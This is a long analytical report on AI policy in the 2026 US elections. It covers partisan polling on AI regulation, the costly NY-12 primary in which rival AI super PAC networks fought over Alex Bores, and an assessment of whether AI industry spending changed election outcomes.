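The election gave Democrats a reason to present AI as their issue. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership. In the letter, published by his Senate office (2026), Hickenlooper asked both men for a "day-one plan" and named AI safety as one of the party's three priorities. He also suggested a select committee on AI, partly to position Democrats as "the party Americans trust to act in their best interests".

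Van Hollen was already making AI central to his campaign. In *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, Popli (2026) quotes him comparing the Senate to "a glacier" next to the "rushing stream" of AI's risks. He wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for harm, and changes to Senate procedure so that corporate opposition could not stall bills indefinitely. In his written plan, he promised to start with bipartisan bills and a joint committee of both parties, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. By 4 December, Democrats were arguing that AI's growth called for prompt action in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

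### Whether voters are dividing too

Democratic and Republican voters differ over regulation much less than Trump and Van Hollen do. In the recent Navigator, USC, Reuters/Ipsos and Annenberg surveys, the share who wanted more or stricter regulation, or thought the government was doing too little, was 13 to 22 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Most Republicans in all four surveys also took that side, which puts the typical Republican voter closer to Hawley than to Trump on this question.

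Labow reports that in the AP–NORC survey of September 2026, the parties' voters disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries than about protecting workers or keeping AI under human control. The environment divided the parties long before AI did, so a debate about data centres and the climate would probably split voters more than one about testing models.

Only 31% of adults in that survey approved of how Trump was handling AI. Roughly four in ten Americans are Republicans or lean Republican, so even if all the approval came from them, about a quarter of them did not say they approved.

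The Democrats had not clearly gained from this. When AP–NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Democrats' two-point lead is smaller than the survey's margin of error, which was 2.9 points for 2,140 respondents.

That margin applies to a single percentage near 50%. A lead is the difference between two percentages from the same sample, and it varies more by chance because replacing a Democrat in the sample with a Republican lowers one figure and raises the other. Adding the two shares, subtracting the square of the lead and taking the square root gives √(0.23 + 0.21 − 0.02²) = 0.663, compared with 0.5 for a single share of 50%. The margin on the lead is therefore 2.9 × 0.663 ÷ 0.5, or about 3.8 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a Republican lead of two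 points to a Democratic lead of six. The finding that more people trusted neither party than trusted either one is much safer, because those gaps are 16 and 18 points.

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a poll taken a week earlier, seems to contradict this. It surveyed 1,074 likely voters between 16 and 20 September 2026 and reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, though its public summary does not give the size. It also found that 64% wanted government regulation of AI, while 26% would leave it to the free market. Support for regulation was up from 61% in March, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

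Both polls could be right. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, and Democrats were the more motivated party in 2026, while AP–NORC surveyed all adults and let them choose "neither". A voter who distrusts both parties on AI but leans Democratic would count for the Democrats if a pollster pressed for a choice. Rasmussen also reported around then that Democrats led by eight points in the race for Congress and were ahead on national security, usually a strong subject for Republicans. An advantage on AI may therefore have reflected broader support for the party that month. To show that AI itself was helping Democrats, a pollster would have to find that they had a larger lead on AI than overall.

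Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October faulted both the administration and Congress for not taking AI's risks seriously enough. That finding does not compare the parties, so it can't show that either had gained. Curi called AI a "wedge issue" on election day. The term refers to an issue that splits a party's supporters from their leaders, which describes the Republicans' difficulty with AI better than a simple division between the parties does.

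### Whether AI will follow climate change

An issue is polarised when someone's party strongly predicts their position on it. Climate change became polarised after starting out much as AI did. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In the late 1990s Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008 the share saying so was more than 30 points higher among Democrats, and in 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions. The 99–1 vote on state AI laws is therefore poor evidence that the parties will keep agreeing on AI.

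People who expect AI to divide the parties in the same way can point to the party leaders. Trump has called both climate change and the dangers of AI a hoax, and Democrats such as Hickenlooper want their party to own the issue. Starting in January, a Democratic Congress can send AI bills to a Republican president, and each veto would show voters which side their party is on. Opinion of AI companies has already begun to divide by party, with Republicans warming to them since 2024 and Democrats turning against them.

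Surveys taken after Trump's "hoax" posts in mid-September are part of the evidence against AI becoming a party issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos, USC and Navigator surveys, between 61% and 68% of Republican voters still favoured more regulation or said the government was doing too little. Their support did not obviously collapse, though a few weeks may be too short for a president's view to spread.

The industry is also more divided than the oil and coal companies were. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have all called for restraint, and the two funded networks each support candidates from both parties. Data centres upset people in Republican towns as well as Democratic ones. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still working together three years after their first hearing, pressing congressional leaders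 for a vote on their testing bill. But climate policy also had Republican allies, including John McCain, and they became fewer as the issue became more partisan.

Repeated surveys could show which account is right. If AI is polarising, Annenberg's 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on regulation should widen, with Republican support falling below half while Democratic support holds. The 39% who trust neither party should also shrink as people come to trust their own. If both figures barely change through a year of votes and vetoes, the comparison with climate will look much weaker.

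Separate votes in Congress on each part of the issue would show more clearly where the parties disagree. A vote on a bill for government testing of advanced models, without preemption of state laws, would show whether Republicans object to safety rules themselves. If 15 Republican senators voted for that bill and two voted for a federal minimum standard that states could exceed, the parties would be divided more over who regulates AI than over whether anyone should. That seems the most likely outcome for now, because testing has supporters in both parties, while preemption and liability directly affect the industry's interests and Republican leaders have already taken positions on them.

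Trump could also affect whether AI becomes a party issue. If he signed an AI testing law and Republican support for regulation then jumped, many Republican voters would evidently have been following him. If their support hardly moved, they probably have their own reasons for their views on AI, and the next Republican presidential candidate would have more freedom to disagree with him.

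## The primary in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan, including Midtown, the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side. It is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic districts in the country. Jerry Nadler, its long-serving congressman, announced in September 2025 that he would retire, and a large field of Democrats entered the primary of 23 June 2026 to replace him. It was the only race of 2026 in which the two AI networks spent heavily on opposite sides, one supporting Alex Bores and the other opposing him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI safety rules.

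### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and has represented part of the Upper East Side in the state Assembly since 2023. He previously worked for five years at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He says he left in 2019 because he objected to its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. In the Assembly he co-wrote the RAISE Act. He announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress.

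Leading the Future named Bores as its first target the next month, while Governor Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill. Newsday (2026) reports that the network opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version she signed. But it kept campaigning against him and described his views as extreme.

The network could no longer stop the law, so it was probably trying to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg the message was roughly that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Bores was also likely to seek a federal version of his law if he reached Congress.

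The district was still an unusual place for this fight. Morten Bay, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told Newsday that it was too liberal to be an obvious investment for donors friendly to President Trump. Lasher, Bores' main rival, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so defeating Bores would probably send another supporter of the act to Washington.

### What voters heard

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, attacked Bores over Palantir's work for ICE, a damaging subject in a Democratic primary, even though Leading the Future's donors included Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder. By 19 February 2026, the network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, then entered the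 race with $450,000 in support of him.

Bores and his allies argued that the AI industry's richest donors wanted to stop him because he had passed a strong safety law. A week before the vote, Bores presented the race as a test of whether politicians could restrain AI in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). In a fundraising appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, one supporter accused Leading the Future of trying to destroy one safety-conscious politician to frighten the rest.

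The attacks brought Bores attention. Nguyen (2026), in *AI tried to bury this politician*, suggested in May that Bores might be the real winner of the networks' fight because people had heard of him. Chris Coffey, a Democratic strategist who supported Lasher, joked about wondering whether the group attacking Bores was secretly working with him.

The effect on his fundraising is harder to judge. By 3 June his campaign had raised $3.7 million, about $1 million more than Lasher's but less than those of two other rivals, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway. As of February, only 12% of his contributions had come from inside the district. Transformer counted about $357,000 in donations from employees of five large AI and technology companies, including $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and $57,500 from OpenAI's.

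His rivals used this support against him. In a debate on 4 June, Lasher accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" by leaving out the money that Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire were spending to elect him, according to Fortune (2026). Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future called Bores the candidate whom Anthropic and its investors were paying to send to Congress.

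### How much each side spent

News reports give different totals for the race, partly because they count different groups. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and most other counts are close. Subtracting that amount from Sledge's total leaves about $13.1 million for Public First, which matches the "roughly $13 million" in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

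Two separate counts support the $13.1 million figure for Public First, so it is safer than Stan's own figure of about $15 million. Stan's figure may include an allied group or count some payments twice. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists six payments of exactly $294,142 by Jobs and Democracy PAC between 15 and 17 June, which could be six separate purchases or repeated entries for the same one.

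Rogelberg's total for all the AI-related super PACs is $27 million, with $8 million spent against Bores and $19 million for him. About $6 million of the support therefore came from outside Public First's network. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million. Two smaller super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, were also spending, and Guardrails Alliance added an estimated $285,000 in the last week.

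Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears as a donor in the networks' super PAC filings, although many headlines described the $27 million in spending as a war between the two companies. Much of the money came from people close to the companies, but much also came from a crypto investor, labour unions and donors whose names are not public.

The two networks also spent their money at different times.

| Date | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First, for Bores |
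|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| About 5–8 June | $6.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Final total | About $8.2 million | About $13.1 million |

The June figures come from the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* that Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC each filed in 2026. By then, Leading the Future had spent about four-fifths of its eventual total, and Public First less than a third. Citation Needed's list shows Jobs and Democracy PAC spending about $3.6 million between 15 and 18 June on television, websites, newspapers, billboards and a truck carrying a sign. Even if some of those entries are duplicates, Public First bought much of its advertising after early voting started on 13 June, so some people had voted before they could see it.

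The primary drew 107,890 votes, so the two networks spent about $197 per vote, and all the AI-related groups together spent about $250. The groups supporting Bores spent roughly $505 for each vote he received. The advertising tracker AdImpact ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

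### Lasher's advantages and the result

Lasher had strong local support. Nadler, his former employer, endorsed him, as did Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. His Assembly district was on the Upper West Side, which had been Nadler's base. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports that Bloomberg was the only funder of Stand For New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher. NOTUS puts the super PAC's spending at $10 million, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. That is about $238 for each of Lasher's votes.

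Bores had the support of Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side in Congress for decades, and of several large unions, including the city's main teachers' union. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose endorsement shaped other New York primaries that month, did not endorse anyone in this one. The Verge (2026) noted that this made the race more about the candidates themselves.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
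|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, where Bores lives. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Local ties and age seem to have mattered, but they don't explain why Bores lost precincts near his home. Voters there may have liked Lasher's endorsements or believed the attacks.

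Voters had little reason to choose between Lasher and Bores on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores' law and supported a pause in data centre construction. When an interviewer from The New Yorker asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he could not think of one. Lasher's victory is therefore poor evidence of whether Manhattan Democrats supported AI regulation, as a victory for Bores would have been.

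### Whether the attacks helped him

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

Bores gained a lot of support, but the public polls can't show that the backlash was the reason. They begin in February 2026, about three months after the network announced its campaign, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A poll from 4 to 9 February had Bores at 9%. If that was his true level, months of publicity as the industry's first target had not yet helped him much.

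Pollsters also disagreed. In the last week of February, one put Bores at 11% and another at 20%. Comparing polls by the same firm is safer, and GQR and Hart Research each published polls in late winter and in May.

| Pollster and dates | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, 25 February – 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% |
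| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% |

Bores gained 15 points in GQR's polls and two in Hart's. Lasher gained 12 and six, so on average the two men rose by about the same amount, although no AI network was attacking Lasher. Both probably picked up undecided voters and people who had first named Schlossberg because they knew his family. GQR also seems to have handled undecided voters differently in its second poll, which may exaggerate both candidates' gains. Publicity from the attacks could still have helped Bores, who might have gained less without it, but his rise alone doesn't show that it did.

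The late spending on Bores's behalf had no obvious effect either. An Emerson College poll on 16–17 May had Lasher ahead of him by 22% to 20%, with 32% undecided. Bores's share of the two-candidate vote was 47.6% in that poll and 47.3% on election day, after Public First had spent at least $9 million more. The comparison is very rough, because only about 180 people in the poll chose either man, for a margin of error of about seven points. The advertising could have moved several thousand votes without the change showing up in the polls.

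### What one race cannot settle

Bores would have finished with the same 34.9% if the attacks had lowered his share by five points and favourable advertising and publicity had raised it by five, or if none of it had changed any votes. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need a similar candidate whom the networks had ignored, or neighbourhoods that saw the advertisements at random, and this race had neither. The networks also chose Bores because he was prominent on AI, so a comparison with other candidates would have to account for that.

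Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is 2% of the votes cast, a small enough share that Leading the Future's attack advertisements could have decided the race. Bloomberg's money or Nadler's endorsement could also have decided it, so nobody can show that the advertisements did.

### How each side explained the result

Leading the Future made little of its apparent success. When Axios asked about Bores' defeat, Vlasto replied only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. The network may equally have been embarrassed that the winner had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election, which is fair if the network's only aim was to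 keep Bores out of Congress.

Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First told Newsday that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". The result supports him on policy. But his network still spent $13.1 million to choose between two candidates it liked, most likely because other lawmakers would have doubted its promise to defend them if it had abandoned the first politician the industry attacked. Kovacevich thought the network also wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and it failed to do that.

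In his concession speech, Bores said that some of the world's most powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". In his article before the vote, he had also claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* (2026). If so, the threat of spending may have influenced Democrats outside Bores's own race. But he was trying to rally supporters when he wrote the article, and his account alone does not establish the claim.

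*The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), a report published the day after the vote, called the outcome a draw. The evidence best supports that reading, at least for AI policy. Leading the Future defeated Bores, its named target, but the winner, Lasher, also held views it objected to. Public First could accept Lasher but couldn't claim credit for his win. Lasher owed neither network anything, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

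## Whether the money changed who won in 2026

The primary in New York's 12th district drew more AI money than any other contest of 2026. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Curi puts Elon Musk's donations at more than $400 million, though those were not mainly about AI policy. The AI groups' candidates won most of their primaries, but Leading the Future's candidates lost most of the close races in November. It is hard to judge the money's effect from either result, because many of the primary winners would have won anyway and the country swung heavily to the Democrats in November.

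### Where the AI money went

Counts of total AI election spending differ. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), using Transformer's tracker, puts it at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups favouring light rules spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million. By this count, about three-fifths of the money came from the side that wants more regulation, so a headline that "AI money" lost would combine two groups with opposite aims.

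Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, puts spending by groups favouring light AI rules at a little over $29 million. By Citation Needed's count, Leading the Future spent almost exactly that much supporting candidates, so Rouhandeh's figure probably leaves out the $8.2 million the group spent against Alex Bores.

White also divides the $79 million by party, counting $50.2 million as help for Democrats and $28.8 million as help for Republicans. This does not mean that the industry preferred Democrats, because White seems to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for that candidate's Democratic rivals. The $50.2 million would therefore include the $21.3 million that the two networks spent for and against Bores.

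The two networks spent most of their money, $50.7 million by Sledge's count, on primaries. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections of all kinds by 26 October. Adding the primary spending gives a total of about $58 million, 5% of which is $2.9 million. Even if all of that $2.9 million came from Leading the Future, more than half of its general-election money went to seats that were not in doubt.

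The network had $34 million at about that time and could have bought far more advertising in close races, but chose not to. Its November results therefore can't show what a full effort would have achieved. The 5% figure also leaves out the last week of the campaign, when the network was still advertising in South Carolina.

### The record in primaries

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost in Illinois's 2nd district after the network spent $1.4 million on his behalf. If Bores' defeat counts as a success, the network got the result it wanted in 26 of 27 decided primaries, or 96%. Public First supported candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores' race, a success rate of 91%.

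Public First's record looks very different when measured in dollars, because it spent more than half of its money supporting Bores. It spent much less on most of the other ten races. The next largest sum that Citation Needed lists was $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina.

Many of the winners were strong candidates before the networks spent money on them. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and nearly $1 million on Joseph Morelle, both sitting Democratic members from New York. Fox News reported that the group also planned to spend $1.5 million on Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, all Republicans in reliably Republican districts. All three faced primary challengers, so outside money might have mattered, but President Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan, and his endorsement helps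 a great deal in a Republican primary.

The two networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Public First's Republican arm spent $808,300 supporting Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, and Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $252,901 supporting him in July. Each network could count Hern among its winners, although they want opposite things from Congress.

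The crypto and AI super PACs did less well where they spent the most. *Election results* (White) compares what they wanted with the primary outcomes for 88 seats that were on the ballot in November. They met their goal in 80 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. An early example was the Illinois primaries in March, where the two industries mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

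### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. According to Stan, two of Leading the Future's super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Other counts range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Building the Future supplied about half of the money. Some of the total was spent on Graham's primary runoff.

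Rouhandeh found that AI groups had given Graham more than three times as much support as they gave any other candidate. He thought this had less to do with Graham's record on AI than with the industry losing allies. Andrews ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), they presented Graham as the president's puppet, more concerned with promoting his data centre than with reducing the cost of living.

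The industry's support may therefore have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable, or it may have helped him, but not enough to win. If the advertising gained him one point and the national mood lost him eight, the $4.8 million would still look wasted. Republicans lost other Senate seats that year without comparable help from AI groups. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists only crypto money for the Texas race, in which the Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton. In Kansas, Roger Marshall lost with only $81,000 of AI money supporting him.

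### The other close races in November

White tracked 16 competitive general elections that had attracted crypto or AI money. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 of them, and the side with the tech money had lost nine of those. Most of the money in those races was spent for or against crypto's targets, so this total is weak evidence about the AI networks unless their races are counted separately.

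The table does that for the two networks and for Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with Leading the Future. It draws mainly on White's results. Three of the races, in Montana, Arizona and California, were still too close to call when White wrote. Two days later, Gage counted all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets as losers, including Flint, Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez.

| Seat | AI group and its choice | Amount | Outcome for the group |
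|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, for Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost in November |
| Arizona 1st | Leading the Future, for Feely (R) | Not listed | Lost |
| California 34th | Leading the Future, for Gomez (D) | Not listed | Lost |
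| Alabama 2nd | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000, in the primary | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
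| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Marshall (R) | Up to $81,000 | Lost |

Leading the Future and its ally lost all nine of their races, but eight of their candidates were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Public First's only losing candidate was also a Republican, and the group opposed a Republican in Colorado. A candidate's party predicts these results at least as well as the source of the money does.

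Gomez is the exception. A swing between the parties can't explain his defeat, because he was a Democrat running against a democratic socialist. Anger at established Democrats could have caused it, and so could the advertisements that Guardrails Alliance ran against him.

### How a win rate misleads

Both AI networks imitated Fairshake, the crypto network whose results were the hardest to defend after the election. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that crypto committees had about $260 million to spend and lost several of their best-known races. The industry's most expensive loss was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Fairshake's spokesman nevertheless told a newsletter that the network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%.

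White grouped those races by how predictable they had been. The Fairshake network won all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 (56%) where the outcome was open. About half of the $154.5 million it spent was on the losing side.

White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, so the spokesman's figure was roughly accurate, but most of the wins came in safe seats. If Fairshake had lost all 18 open races, its win rate would still have been 80%. Safe seats are also cheap to add. Crypto super PACs spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats in 2026. At that price, Fairshake could have entered another 100 safe races for $15 million and raised its win rate to 96% without influencing any result.

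A similar calculation is possible for the AI networks, although the data are more limited. Citation Needed lists 50 candidates whom Leading the Future supported or opposed. The network's side lost Jackson's race and the five November races in the table, so it could claim at most 44 successes. For Public First, Citation Needed lists 14 candidates and seems to leave out Evans, whom White adds. Bores and Marques lost, so Public First could claim at most 13 successes out of 15.

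| Network | All races | Races with an uncertain outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 84 of 92 (91%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Leading the Future | At most 44 of 50 (88%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Public First | At most 13 of 15 (87%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

For the AI networks, the last column covers the competitive November seats plus the Bores primary, which Leading the Future won and Public First lost. This is a little unfair to both, because each may have won other close primaries that aren't counted here, while Fairshake's figure includes such races. With so few contests, one different result would change the percentages a lot. All three networks could advertise a success rate near 90%, but none won much more than half of the contests that were in doubt.

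The distinction between safe and open races is also flawed, because it relies on ratings from late in the campaign. White's tracker counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker uses Cook's ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House. By then the swing to the Democrats was visible, and forecasters had moved many Republican seats into the competitive group.

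Flint's district in Montana shows how using late ratings distorts the networks' record. Fox News called the district reliably Republican when Leading the Future chose him, but the race was competitive by late October, so his defeat counted as a loss in an open race. Races that stayed safe still counted as safe. This helps produce the perfect record of 74 out of 74 in safe races, and it makes the record in open races look worse than the networks' original judgement was. Using ratings from the day a network first spent money would give a fairer score.

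### Candidates known for regulating AI

Some candidates in 2026 had made AI regulation part of their public identity. Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate seat, and Manny Rutinel unseated Evans in Colorado. You Can Push Back, the super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary.

These victories show that a candidate can campaign for strict AI rules and win a close race, which some Democratic strategists had doubted. The position itself may not have won them votes, though. Rogers, El-Sayed's opponent, had also said that AI development must slow down, so voters who worried about AI had less reason to prefer El-Sayed than his supporters suggested. And Evans was one of many Republican members who lost their seats that night.

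Curi named two other Democrats as tests of the movement's strength. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, ran for a San Francisco seat, and Matt Little ran in Minnesota, calling for a national ban on data centre construction. Wiener's race was weak evidence about voters elsewhere, because San Francisco was always going to elect a Democrat. If Little won, it would be hard to tell how much was due to his position on data centres and how much to the Democrats' strong year.

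Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. Axios reports that he defied the administration for months and won his race for the state Senate in June. His win suggests that a Republican can oppose the president on AI and keep the support of Republican voters, at least in Utah.

### Meta's choices in the states

Meta's record is harder to assess because Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker, covers only federal races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* shows that Meta worked through two smaller committees early in the year, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. It describes the two committees that held most of Meta's money as dormant, which helps explain why the company had spent so little by late June.

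The pace seems to have picked up later. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported spending by super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate.

A win rate would be even less informative for Meta than for the federal networks, because most state legislative districts are safe for one party. A better test would be whether, in the few open primaries where Meta spent heavily on one side, the candidates it favored did better than local observers had expected.

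### Why the losses don't prove that the money failed

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. Both descriptions fit the results, but the spending could have gained votes for the industry's side in every race even if that side had lost them all.

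*What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026), written the morning after the election, cites an NBC projection of at least 258 House seats for the Democrats. They had also taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including those in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost their close races. In a swing this large, one would expect those losses whether the networks' money had made no difference or had helped each candidate by a point or two.

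Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI "booster", and by the morning after the election, 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters. This is little evidence that AI contributed to their defeats unless we know what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 80% were, a random group of 15 would contain 12 boosters on average, and 13 or more about 40% of the time. Republicans also scored much higher than Democrats on support for data centres, so a wave that removed Republicans would remove supporters of data centres whether or not anyone voted on that issue.

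The same caution applies to the groups that did well. Tomorrow Together spent against six Republicans, and all six lost. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) presents this as a striking success for supporters of regulation. But a Democratic group chose those targets in the autumn, when it could already see which Republicans were vulnerable. If each target had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all six would lose about one time in four. The true chance is higher, because a national swing moves races together. This reasoning also applies to Guardrails Alliance's five successes, except for Gomez's defeat.

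AI may still have influenced the election as an issue, regardless of whether the advertising had an effect. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that larger shares cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Voters could name several major factors, so the poll does not show which one decided their vote.

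### What research finds about campaign advertising

Political scientists have studied the effect of campaigns with field experiments, a better method than counting wins. A campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare their later choices with those of similar voters it did not contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 of these experiments and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero.

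They did find that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot-measure contests, where a party label does not tell voters how to vote. Contact long before a general election also had some effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before people voted. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail rather than television, so the result does not fully apply to super PACs, which spend heavily on advertisements.

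*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the border between two television markets. Such counties usually have similar voters but can see very different amounts of advertising. Across elections from 2000 to 2018, the candidate with more advertisements gained some votes. The effect was much larger for offices below the presidency and came mainly from changing people's minds rather than getting supporters to vote.

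The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A single visit or leaflet may have no measurable effect in a general election, even though a large, lasting advantage in television advertising moves a small share of voters. The advertising effect depends on having more ads than the other side, so two networks that spend equally for and against the same candidate may largely offset each other.

The effect of advertising also seems to fade quickly. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) persuaded the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, to let them randomly choose when and how heavily it advertised in different television markets. The ads noticeably raised Perry's support, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

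This research suggests that the AI networks spent most of their money where it had the best chance of working, in primaries. They may therefore have changed some primary results, particularly in crowded races where no candidate was well known. In a Senate race, $4.8 million is a modest sum, and any effect in November is likely to be small and noticeable only in a very close race.

### What comparison would isolate the effect

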